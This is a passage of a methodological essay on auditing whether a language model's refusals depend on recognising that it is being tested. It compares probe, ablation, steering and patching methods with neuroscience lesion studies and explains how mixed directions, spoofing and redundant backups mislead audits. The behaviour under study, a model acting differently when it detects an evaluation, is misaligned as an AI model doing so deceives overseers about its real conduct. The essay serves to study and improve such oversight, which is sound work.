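Two years later the same three researchers, working with a larger team, did recover the circuit in *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity from Spiking Activity* (Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues, 2013). The original analysis had smoothed each neuron's spikes into a firing rate and fitted an autoregressive model, which can predict negative rates when inhibition is strong. The new model instead predicts the probability of a spike in each brief interval, using an S-shaped function that keeps the probability between 0 and 1. The team also measured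 a connection's strength by the net effect that a spike in one neuron has on the other's tendency to fire, summed over the following moments, instead of by the improvement in prediction.

The missing PY-to-PD connection came out weakest in all four animals only with both the new model and the new measure of strength. With the new measure alone it was weakest in two, and with the new model alone it was weakest in none. Statistical significance did not help identify the missing connection, because about 15 seconds of data was enough to make all six possible links highly significant.

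The team still needed to know roughly how many connections to expect, because their model gives every connection some strength and they had to choose a threshold. They also knew the right answer while developing the method. Their experiment with picrotoxin, a drug that blocks inhibitory transmission in this circuit, is better evidence. After they applied the drug, the estimated strengths of the five real connections fell by 85% on average, and the missing connection remained the weakest.

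Gerhard and colleagues fixed a poor statistical model, which is a different problem from a hidden common cause. They think unseen inputs matter little here because the three types of neuron can produce the rhythm by themselves, but they expect such inputs to matter in larger networks. In the example with Z, a linear model describes the recorded signals perfectly, but the result is still misleading.

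### What an intervention settles

Ablation avoids the problem of hidden common causes because the auditor sets the component's value and nothing else can affect it. Any change in the output must therefore come from the component, but the change doesn't establish what the component represents. The removed component may contain a factor the auditor overlooked, whereas the unrecorded cause in a Granger analysis lies outside the signals under study.

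Suppose a model represents "this is a test" and "this is unethical" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, called *t* and *u*. The auditor has a direction labelled "this is a test", but it is really an equal mix of the two:

*d* = (*t* + *u*) / √2

On a harmful request in a test, the activations have a value of 1 along both *t* and *u*. The model's tendency to refuse equals the value along *u*, so it refuses because the request is unethical and would also refuse outside a test. Subtracting √2 times *d* lowers both values by 1.

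| Intervention | Value along *t* ("test") | Value along *u* ("unethical") | Tendency to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract the mixed direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract only *t* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract only *u* | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor sees the refusals disappear and wrongly concludes that they relied on evaluation awareness. Repeating the experiment with a random direction would not reveal the mistake. In a model with thousands of dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with *u*, so subtracting it would leave the refusals intact, and the auditor might take this as confirmation.

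Researchers usually find a direction by averaging the activations over one set of prompts and subtracting the average over another, which can easily produce a mixture like this. If every test prompt contains an unethical request and no ordinary prompt does, the difference is *t* + *u*. If 80% of the test prompts and 20% of the ordinary ones do, it is *t* + 0.6*u*. The *u* term disappears only if both sets contain the same share of unethical requests.

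In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) decomposed vectors made by this method in two models. They paired similar activations from the two sets of texts and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. A vector meant to represent "unsafe" text contained directions for various dangerous subjects and one that led the model to call a request illegal or unethical. This last direction counteracted the others, and removing it clearly changed the vector's effect in the earlier of the two layers tested in each model. A mixed direction can therefore hide an effect as well as create one. A language model named the parts after comparing steered and unsteered answers, so the names are somewhat uncertain.

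### Evaluation awareness and refusal in the same neurons

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) present direct evidence of this kind of mixing for evaluation awareness. They studied QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering and sometimes remarks that it is probably being tested. They searched for neurons, the individual units within a layer, whose activity differed between sentences with such remarks and the rest of the same reasoning. They then fixed each of the highest-ranked neurons at its average value in the other sentences. Fixing 5,000 neurons almost eliminated the remarks, and fixing more of them steadily reduced refusals.

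Earlier researchers had found a similar connection by steering. Feng and colleagues point out that steering cannot show whether the direction changes refusals by changing evaluation awareness or simply overlaps with whatever drives refusals. Their own intervention could work by removing the remarks from the reasoning, by weakening unspoken awareness, or by changing what the neurons contribute directly to a refusal direction.

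To measure the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, the researchers repeated the intervention but left the neurons' original output along the refusal direction in place. The remarks stayed rare, and about half of the fall in refusals (48–57%) disappeared. The missing remarks explained only 4–10% of the fall, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The remaining 39–47% is an upper limit on the effect of unspoken awareness, since it includes the effects of any other internal changes.

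A separate comparison used only questions on which the model never remarked on being tested, with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 of the selected neurons still lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. Some of the selected neurons seem more related to refusing than to tests. One promotes words such as "test" and "testing", while another promotes "refuse" and "avoid". Only three of the 147 sentences used to find the neurons contained explicit refusals, so refusals in those sentences are not the only reason that refusal-related neurons were selected.

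These shares come from one model and one method of finding refusal directions, which may miss part of what drives refusals. Whether an auditor should count the neurons' direct contribution as part of the effect also depends on what activated them. It should count if they became active because the model recognised a test, since their push towards refusal is then part of how recognition leads to refusal, but not if they became active because the request was harmful. Leaving the contribution in place does not reveal what activated the neurons, so the auditor needs prompts in which testing and harmfulness vary separately.

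### Cues that come with other information

An auditor can also remove a cue from the prompt. Anyone can read the deleted words, but the effect of deleting them can still be hard to interpret, because a single sentence often carries several pieces of information. Suppose a prompt for a model that manages computers includes the sentence "This is an exercise, and no real systems are connected." Deleting it removes both a sign of testing and the information that mistakes would do no damage. If the model then refuses more often, it may be reacting to the higher stakes rather than to the missing sign of testing.

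The auditor can learn more by splitting the sentence and trying all four combinations. These refusal rates are made up:

| | Prompt mentions that no real systems are connected | Prompt does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mentions an exercise | 40% | 70% |
| Prompt does not mention it | 42% | 71% |

Deleting the whole sentence raises refusals by 31 percentage points, but deleting only the mention of an exercise raises them by one or two. The auditor can't yet conclude that evaluation awareness is unimportant, because a model told that no real systems are connected may infer that it is in a test. Giving the model a different reason to think the stakes are low, such as a recent backup of every file, would help separate the effect of low stakes from that of evaluation awareness.

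The layout of a prompt can also be a cue. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes meant to detect evaluation awareness in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova trained one this way, then had another model rewrite ordinary requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple-choice questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect.

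Devbunova then trained a probe on four sets of prompts that crossed purpose with format, and it mislabelled only 7.2% of the reformatted requests. This is encouraging, but each combination came from a single type of source, and the informal "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources. The result may also not carry over to larger models, because *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that format matters less and context more as models grow.

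The model that did the rewriting sometimes filled in answers, although its instructions were only to change the format. The standard probe labelled 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests when these answers were present, and 94–95% after Devbunova removed them, so the answers had hidden part of the effect of format. An auditor who edits a cue should therefore read the edited prompts to check that nothing else has changed.

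### Deriving a direction more than once

Matching prompts also helps an auditor look for a direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, style and length and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or ordinary use. According to the paper, the resulting direction is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching removes differences in subject and length, but the direction may still depend heavily on the wording that signals a test.

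In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much a direction depends on the prompt's wording. He wrote six ways of presenting a prompt as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, combined them in all 36 ways around identical tasks, and derived a direction from each combination in ten models. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A direction can therefore look stable when an auditor repeats the procedure with new tasks, but still change greatly with new wording.

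Noël did not steer with these directions, so two of them might still affect behaviour in the same way through the part they share. Averaging the directions could help isolate that part. Suppose each direction consists of the shared part and a part specific to its wording, and the specific parts are unrelated to one another. A cosine of 0.37 between directions then implies a cosine of about 0.61 between each direction and the shared part. Averaging nine directions would raise the latter to about 0.92. Noël also arrives at about nine wordings, but for comparing probe scores between models, assuming the models differ as much as published scores imply.

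Averaging can't remove anything that all the wordings have in common. If every test prompt contains a harmful request and the ordinary prompts don't, the averaged direction will still include harmfulness, however many wordings the auditor tries. The auditor should also ablate each direction separately, because an average can hide differences between their effects.

Changing the format is a stricter check than changing the wording. For each concept, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) builds separate vectors from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French, and multiple-choice questions. It then adds each vector to prompts unlike the ones it came from and measures how much this raises the probability of the answer that fits the concept. An auditor could do the same with test directions built from multiple-choice exams, simulated office work and coding tasks.

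### Checking what else a direction responds to

The mixed direction *d* would fail a simple check, because its value is 0.71 both on a harmless test and on an unethical request in ordinary use. An auditor who looked only at harmful tests and harmless ordinary prompts would miss this, since *d* separates those two groups perfectly.

Widely used data can have the same weakness. Noël examined 400 prompts that several research groups had used to score directions for evaluation awareness. A classifier using only which words each prompt contained separated the tests from the ordinary prompts with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tests were artificial multiple-choice questions, while the ordinary prompts were real user requests. Noël also built control directions from activations with randomly shuffled labels, so the directions carried no information about testing. These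 controls reached 70–116% of the published scores for four models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* also validated its directions on this type of data, so good scores on such data cannot show that the directions capture context.

The auditor can also look for changes in other behaviour. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models to change refusal, bias or false statements and measured the effects on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety. They call unintended changes "entanglement" and calculate it from the datasets outside the area they were trying to change:

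Entanglement = √(average of the squared changes in score)

Siu and colleagues squared the changes so that increases and decreases would not cancel out. Every method they tried had substantial side effects. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26%, and steering against false statements shifted political views right in some cases and left in others. Siu and colleagues do not claim to explain these side effects. The effects don't prove that a direction is a mixture, because one behaviour may depend on another, but an auditor can use them as a list of alternative explanations to test.

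If harmfulness is one of these, the auditor can derive a separate direction for it, remove the part of the "test" direction that lies along it, and repeat the ablation. In the worked example this leaves only *t*, and ablating it doesn't change the refusals. With a real model the result would be less certain, because the harmfulness direction may also be a mixture, and the overlap may be part of how recognising a test affects refusals.

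An auditor who claims that refusals rely on evaluation awareness must show that the ablation's effect follows recognition of a test when harmfulness, stakes and format stay the same. To do this, the auditor needs matched prompts that vary each factor separately, directions computed from prompts in several wordings and formats, and a measurement of how each direction responds to the other factors. If the auditor cannot separate recognition of a test from one of these factors, the auditor must name both in the claim.

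## Choosing what to put in place of the removed part

An auditor who has isolated a "this is a test" direction must still choose what value to give the activations along it during the ablation. No value represents absence, because later layers process a zero as they would any other value. If the model never produces a zero there in normal use, the ablation may cause a response that never occurs in the intact model, and the auditor could mistake that response for evidence that the model relies on the direction.

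Granger analysis avoids this problem because it uses activity recorded from an undisturbed brain. It also assumes that the signals' statistics stay stable throughout the recording. Silencing part of the brain breaks that stability, and experiments on rats and songbirds show how misleading the results of silencing can be.

### Silencing one area can disturb another

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, compared brief silencing with permanent damage to the same brain areas. They trained five rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, then injected the motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. The rats' performance collapsed. But the same laboratory had found that rats still had this skill 5–10 days after losing a much larger part of the motor cortex. One rat that underwent both procedures failed under the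 lowest dose of the drug, but it performed as well as before when tested ten days after the researchers destroyed its motor cortex.

In zebra finches, an area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which is thought to control the timing of song. Birds that had lost Nif on both sides sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. Birds with the drug muscimol in Nif sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults without HVC. Injecting the drug just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the abnormal songs were not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

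To find out what happens in the first two days, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. In the four birds with a nearly complete lesion, HVC's background activity dropped at once and recovered over several hours. Its activity during singing took two or three days to return to its old pattern, and the song was back to normal by the second day. Birds that had lost more of Nif had a greater initial disturbance in HVC. In a simulation, HVC recovered in a similar way if its neurons adjusted their own excitability, although they don't rule out other mechanisms.

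A circuit is "permissive" if a behaviour needs its activity but no information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour can't get elsewhere. Nif appears to be permissive for adult song, but brief silencing alone would have made it look instructive.

In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) tested whether the primary visual cortex (V1) plays an instructive or a permissive role in 13 mice trained to detect faint patterns. Silencing V1 on a third of the trials severely impaired detection. When the researchers silenced it throughout every session, the mice largely recovered by the first full day. The impairment came back within the same session when occasional silencing resumed, which would be unexpected if other areas had adjusted to the loss of a merely permissive input. The researchers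 conclude that mice normally rely on V1 but can switch to other areas. Some V1 activity survived the silencing, so the mice may also have learned to use what remained, though mice with permanent V1 lesions also recovered substantially.

An AI model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so its later layers will not readjust over the following days as HVC did, although other components may make up for some of the loss within the same run. Neuroscientists using muscimol can only silence Nif, but an auditor could hold an equivalent component at its average and remove only the information carried by its variation around that average. An auditor can also confine the change to one component. In brain experiments, according to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, researchers who make sure to silence a whole area risk silencing its neighbours too.

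### Common replacement values

In the table, S(x) is again the value of part S on input x, and v is the replacement value. M(x) is the model's output, M(x; S=v) is its output after the replacement, and the loss L measures how far apart the two are. The reference set is the inputs the auditor uses to calculate v.

| Ablation | Replacement value on input x |
|---|---|
| Zero | v = 0 |
| Mean | v = average of S(x′) over the reference set |
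| Noise | v = S(x) + random noise with mean zero |
| Resample | v = S(x′), where x′ is a random input from the reference set |
| Counterfactual | v = S(x*), where x* is an input chosen to match x except in the information under test |
| Optimal | v = the constant that minimises the average of L(M(x; S=v), M(x)) |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced optimal ablation, which replaces the value of S with a constant trained while the model's weights stay fixed. They distinguish replacements that depend on the input x, as in noise and counterfactual ablation, from those that don't. A replacement v that doesn't depend on x removes all the information S carried about the input, while one that does may leave some. Researchers often want this from a counterfactual, which should remove one fact and leave the rest, but constructing good matches takes ingenuity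 and may be impossible for some behaviours.

A made-up example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that S is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the rest, and that a later unit computes

10 × max(0, 3 − S)

In normal use S is never below 3, so the unit always outputs 0. Zero ablation sets S to 0, which makes the unit output 30. The auditor would see a large effect, although the unit never responds to S when the model runs normally. Mean ablation sets S to 5 and has no effect.

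Now suppose that S is either 0 or 10, and that the later unit computes

10 × max(0, 2 − |S − 5|)

This unit responds only when S is between 3 and 7, which never happens in normal use. Zero ablation is harmless this time because 0 is one of S's usual values. Mean ablation sets S to its average of 5, a value it never takes in normal use, and this makes the unit output 20.

Resampling avoids both mistakes, since it always uses a value that S really takes. But that value may not fit the rest of the model's state. Suppose S and another part, T, are always equal (both 1 or both −1), and a later unit computes 10 × |S − T|. After resampling, S and T disagree half the time, and the unit then outputs 20 instead of 0.

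The table gives the later unit's average output in each case. Without ablation, the average would always be 0. The noise has three times the standard deviation of S, a multiple that some researchers have used on language models.

| Ablation | S is 4 or 6 | S is 0 or 10 | S always equals T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Mean | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Noise | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Resample | 0 | 0 | 10 |
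| Optimal | 0 | 0 | 10 |

No constant can do better than 10 in the last column, because every constant disagrees with T on some inputs. A replacement that always agreed with T would avoid this problem, but it would also restore what the auditor had removed. In the earlier example with two identical inputs, such a replacement hid the network's complete dependence on one of them.

An auditor could detect the problem in all three cases by recording the later unit, because its output leaves its normal range. In a real model, an auditor can make the same check on the layers after the ablated part. Checking only the replacement value is less reliable, since 5 looks unremarkable between 0 and 10.

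### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson describe two ways a replacement can harm a model's performance. It can delete information about the input that later layers depend on. It can also "spoof" those layers by inserting false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or reacts to a contradiction of a kind absent from its training. An auditor testing for reliance usually wants to measure only the harm from deletion.

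Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation each delete all the information S carried about the input. Optimal ablation does the least damage because it replaces S with the constant that gives the lowest loss. Zero and mean ablation also use a constant, so they can't do better. Resampling gives an average of the losses from many constants, which can't be lower than the minimum. Li and Janson conclude that any extra damage from the other three methods must come from spoofing.

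They measured this damage in the smallest GPT-2 model on sentences like the "Anna and Tom" example, where the model has to choose the right name. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of the loss from resampling and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. By their argument, spoofing accounts for most of the effect researchers usually measure.

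Optimal ablation minimises the loss by design, so a lower loss is not enough to show that it is more accurate. Its agreement with counterfactual ablation is better evidence. For counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson replaced the names in each sentence with random ones, which keeps most of the sentence intact, and ranked the components by the damage this did. That ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from optimal ablation, 0.83 with those from mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 with the one from zero ablation.

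The choice also affects where a fact seems to be stored. In one common experiment, researchers corrupt the words "Eiffel Tower" in a sentence about the tower's location, then restore one group of components at a time to see how much of the model's confidence in "Paris" returns. When Li and Janson corrupted such names with noise in a larger GPT-2 model, restoring a group of five attention layers at the last word recovered at most 20% of the lost confidence. When they used an optimal constant instead, one group recovered 43%. Groups around layers 15–23 recovered 7% on average with noise but less than 2% with the constant. The constant locates the fact more sharply, but nobody can be sure it does so more accurately without knowing where the model really stores the fact.

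Optimal ablation has a serious weakness for audits. Suppose an auditor runs 300 prompts, all of them obvious tests, and the value along the "this is a test" direction is 1 on every one. The optimal constant is then also 1, so the ablation changes nothing, however much the model's refusals rely on recognising a test. Mean ablation and resampling fail in the same way if the auditor takes the values from the same prompts. The reference set must therefore include ordinary requests, or consist entirely of them. Even then, optimal ablation might hide a real dependence, because a constant fitted to preserve the model's answers might do so by pushing later layers towards refusal, much as steering would.

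### How the choice changes a circuit

The replacement value also matters when researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much the result depends on the details of the ablation. Their main example was a circuit in GPT-2, identified by hand, for choosing the right name. The researchers who found it had used mean ablation on whole components and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

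Miller and colleagues tried other reasonable settings. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating at every word instead of only at those specified in the circuit's description. Cutting individual connections, instead of replacing a component's entire output, gave higher scores. Depending on the combination, the circuit scored anywhere from below 0% to above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit alone rates the right name further above the wrong one than the full model does. The settings that best match the original description of the circuit gave a median well above 100%. The score also rose steadily as the researchers used more sentences to calculate the averages.

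They also studied a tiny model built from a written program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position in a text, it calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same in every text. The connection seems unnecessary under resampling, which puts the same positions back, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys them. Like Nif, it supplies something that later parts need but that doesn't depend on the input. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on this model, but they used resampling while the answer key was based on zero ablation. With an answer key based on resampling, all three found the circuit perfectly.

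Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who wants to know how it chooses between names. An auditor of evaluation awareness faces a similar choice between zeroing a direction and setting it to its value in ordinary use.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five models, compared circuits found with different ablations. The score measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. Random circuits score about 0.75. On the name task in GPT-2, one search method scored 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation. In a small Qwen model, the scores were much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16.

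Counterfactual ablation scored best, but Mueller and colleagues say this was to be expected because they also used it to calculate every score. The benchmark includes one model trained to contain a known circuit, so there they could check directly whether the search had found the right connections. On that model, the same search method did slightly worse with counterfactual ablation (0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) than with mean (0.78) or optimal ablation (0.77). One small model can't settle which ablation is best, but the reversal suggests that counterfactual ablation's larger lead in the other results came partly from using the same ablation for both search and scoring.

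### Directions that switch on a dormant pathway

An auditor can also patch a single direction, replacing the activations' value along it with the value from a run on another input and leaving everything else unchanged. The resulting mixture may be a state that neither run would produce, even though both runs are normal.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the danger with a network that simply copies its input. It turns a number x into three hidden values and combines them into an output:

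h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The input affects the output only through h₃. h₁ also varies with the input, but the output does not depend on it. h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but the output would change if it did.

Suppose that x is 1 and the auditor patches in a value from a run where x was 5. The chosen direction gives equal weight to h₁ and h₂ and ignores h₃. The sum of h₁ and h₂ is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch raises it by 4, adding 2 to each. This changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch has only used the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, but the auditor might conclude that this direction carries the input through the network.

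Makelov and colleagues then found a similar effect in GPT-2, again on the name task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as much as possible in the intended way. They applied it to an MLP layer, which processes each position in the text separately. Earlier researchers had found that this layer played no significant role in the task. Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared.

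| Patched part of the MLP layer | Fall in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that later layers can read | 13.5% |
| Only the part that they cannot read | 0% |

Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They test for it by comparing the effect of patching the full direction with the effect of patching only its readable part. If the readable part has much less effect, the direction probably depends on variation that normally has no effect on the model's output.

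In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject both the label and the test. They regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information, which a good method should discover. They also argue that directions that everyone considers genuine fail the test. In the copying network, they split h₃ into its readable and unreadable parts and calculate that patching the readable part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

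That calculation depends on the length of the readable part. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and the readable part of h₃ is shorter than that. After rescaling, the patch raises the output to 5, so h₃ passes the test. This weakens Wu and colleagues' objection, although they write that rescaling would strengthen it. The illusory direction also passes, because in this network its readable part differs from that of h₃ only in length. The example therefore shows neither that the test rejects genuine directions nor that it catches false ones. The GPT-2 layer has many more readable dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

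They object to the GPT-2 evidence because patching the learned direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that such rates are too crude, because several components usually contribute to an answer, and patching three with an effect this large would reliably change it. This seems a fair defence of the measure Makelov and colleagues used, though it doesn't settle whether "illusion" is the right word.

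An auditor doesn't need to settle that either, because a claim of reliance is about the unmodified model, and patching the whole layer shows that the layer doesn't normally help the model choose the right name. Makelov and colleagues mention that two parts of the layer could both carry the information and cancel each other out, although they think this is unlikely to be common. Even then, the layer as a whole wouldn't affect the answer.

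*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general check. It proves that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. If one direction has an effect of 3 and the whole activation has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of about −2. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation without representing the concept any better, because patching it alone leaves out the parts with an opposing effect.

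Training a direction to have as large an effect as possible makes it likely to have more effect than the whole activation it belongs to. Tanyel and Ayvaz used distributed alignment search on movie reviews in a small Qwen model, with an objective that rewards ever larger effects. Just before the output, patching the learned direction moved the model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Across 14 models, changing only the objective, to target the effect of the whole activation, removed most of the excess. At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of the Qwen model, the learned direction had 8.5 times the effect of the whole activation. When the researchers held the later heads' attention patterns fixed, 89% of the direction's effect disappeared, so it had worked mostly by changing which words those heads attended to.

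This check can expose an inflated effect, but it can't show that a direction is genuine, because in the copying network the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested only patching, and only in models without the later training that turns them into assistants, so their numbers don't apply to ablation or steering. Their theory is mildly reassuring about directions computed as a difference between two averages, the usual kind in work on evaluation awareness, which should show no excess if the prompt pairs all differ along a single line. Real prompts seldom differ so simply, though. An auditor should be more suspicious of a direction that was trained to suppress a behaviour, because it may do so by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

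### Removing inputs and reasoning steps

Deleting part of an input can also produce an input unlike any in the model's training data. If accuracy falls when a researcher blanks out patches of an image, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar blank patches. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* uses retraining to make the patches familiar, but the results then describe a new model, as already mentioned.

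Another approach is to prepare the model for missing inputs from the start, as Sultan and Ombao did in some versions of their method. In one of these, the network makes two predictions at every training step, and training reduces the sum of their errors:

Training error = error with all signals + error with a random selection of signals blanked out

The drawback of training a network with some signals missing, but always at least one present, is that the network learns to compensate for the missing ones. If two inputs were identical, the network would learn to use one when the other was missing, so removing either would have little effect. An auditor who receives a finished model also can't choose how its developers trained it.

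For models that write out their reasoning before answering, resampling can avoid unnatural text without retraining. Suppose a model writes "This looks like a test. In that case, I should be careful." Deleting the first sentence leaves "In that case" with nothing to refer to. The auditor can instead cut the reasoning just before that first sentence and have the model continue from there many times. Some continuations will mention a test and others won't, but the model will have written all of them.

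In a made-up experiment, a model refuses 80% of the time when its reasoning contains a remark about a test. Deleting the remark and keeping the later reasoning lowers this to 55%. When the reasoning is instead resampled from that point, the model refuses 76% of the time in continuations that never mention a test. Resampling would normally show the larger effect, because it also captures the remark's influence on later sentences. Deletion shows the larger effect here, so much of the fall from 80% to 55% probably comes from the deletion damaging the text.

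Whether a continuation begins with the remark is random, so a hidden common cause can't explain a difference in refusals between continuations that begin with it and those that don't. But the sentence that replaces the remark may introduce something else, such as a comment that the request is harmful. The remark may also appear later in the reasoning. Discarding every continuation where this happens would favour those in which the model found other reasons to think the request was real, so it is safer to cut again at that point and resample. Even if the model never mentions a test, it may still have recognised one.

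An ablation supports a claim of reliance only if the replacement value comes from inputs that include cases without the information under test, and the auditor must say which inputs these were. The effect must also hold for at least two replacements that would go wrong in different ways, such as an average over ordinary requests and values from individually matched requests, and activations in later layers must stay within their normal range. If the removed direction came from training that rewarded a large effect, the auditor must compare ablating it with patching the whole activation at the same place. An effect that appears with only one replacement is evidence about the altered model, and the auditor must not report it as reliance.

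## Finding backups and compensation before trusting a null result

An auditor might ablate the "this is a test" direction by replacing the value along it with the value from ordinary requests, and find that the model refuses as often as before. The refusals could still rely on recognising a test, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, or later layers may make up for the loss. Granger analysis has a similar weakness, in a form simple enough to calculate.

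### Two signals with the same information

In the earlier example of a hidden common cause, an unrecorded signal Z reached X one step before it reached Y, so X predicted Y. Stramaglia, Angelini and colleagues use almost the same arrangement in *Synergetic and redundant information flow detected by unnormalized Granger causality* (2015), but record two versions of X. Each is Z plus its own noise of variance 0.25, while Y is Z plus noise of variance 0.01.

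| Signals used to predict Y, besides Y's own past | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.01 |
| X₁ only | 0.21 |
| X₂ only | 0.21 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.12 |

Leaving out X₁ raises the error variance by only 0.09, because X₂ supplies most of the same information. Leaving out X₂ raises it by the same amount. These two increases add up to 0.18, but leaving out both signals raises the error variance by 0.89 (the paper gives 0.88). With ten versions of X, leaving one out would raise it by less than 0.003, although any one of them alone would reduce it by 0.80.

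This is redundancy, where signals share information, so removing them one at a time understates what they contribute together. The opposite is synergy, where signals contribute more together than alone. Stramaglia, Cortes and Marinazzo (2014), in *Synergy and redundancy in the Granger causal analysis of dynamical networks*, found an apparent case in recordings of one patient's brain from the ten seconds before an epileptic seizure. When they tested signals in pairs, two contacts on a deep electrode seemed to have no influence on the cortex. When they included all the signals, both appeared to drive it. Each contact improved the predictions only if the model also contained the other.

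The 2014 paper therefore recommends using both kinds of test. A pairwise test detects redundant signals because it measures what a signal adds when no other signal is available, but it can miss synergy. The full test detects synergy by measuring what a signal adds to all the others, which is also why it can miss redundant signals. *Redundant variables and Granger causality* (2009) proposed another remedy, which is to group redundant signals and test them as one. In the example above, grouping X₁ and X₂ raises the total from 0.18 to 0.89.

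### When either part is enough, and when both are necessary

The same two patterns occur in ablation. Suppose a behaviour depends on two parts, A and B, and scores 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Either part is enough (OR) | Both are necessary (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing A | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of removing B | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the separate costs | 0 | 2 |
| Cost of removing both | 1 | 1 |
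| Shapley value of each part | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An auditor who removes one part at a time would find nothing in the OR case and would count the behaviour twice in the AND case. Shapley values, which here average over every order of removal, avoid both errors. With two parts there are only two orders:

Shapley value of A = ½ × (cost of removing A first) + ½ × (cost of removing A after B)

A's value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ in the OR case and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ in the AND case. B has the same value by symmetry, so in both cases the two values add up to 1, the total effect of removing both.

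But these equal values conceal the difference that matters most to an auditor. In the OR case, each part is sufficient and neither is necessary. In the AND case, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. A behaviour to which A and B each contributed half, independently, would also give 0.5 and 0.5. And if ten parts were interchangeable, each would have a Shapley value of only 0.1, so all ten might look unimportant. An interaction term separates the cases:

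Interaction = (cost of removing both) − (cost of removing A after B) − (cost of removing B after A)

This is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for OR, 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for AND, and 0 for independent contributions.

Whether a backup makes a null result misleading depends on what the backup represents. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in a test if either of two parts is active. If one represents "this is a test" and the other "this is harmful", ablating the first changes nothing. That result can reasonably reassure the auditor, because outside a test the model would still recognise the harm and refuse. But if both parts represent "this is a test", the same null result is misleading, because in ordinary use neither part would be active and the model would comply.

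### Lesions in combination

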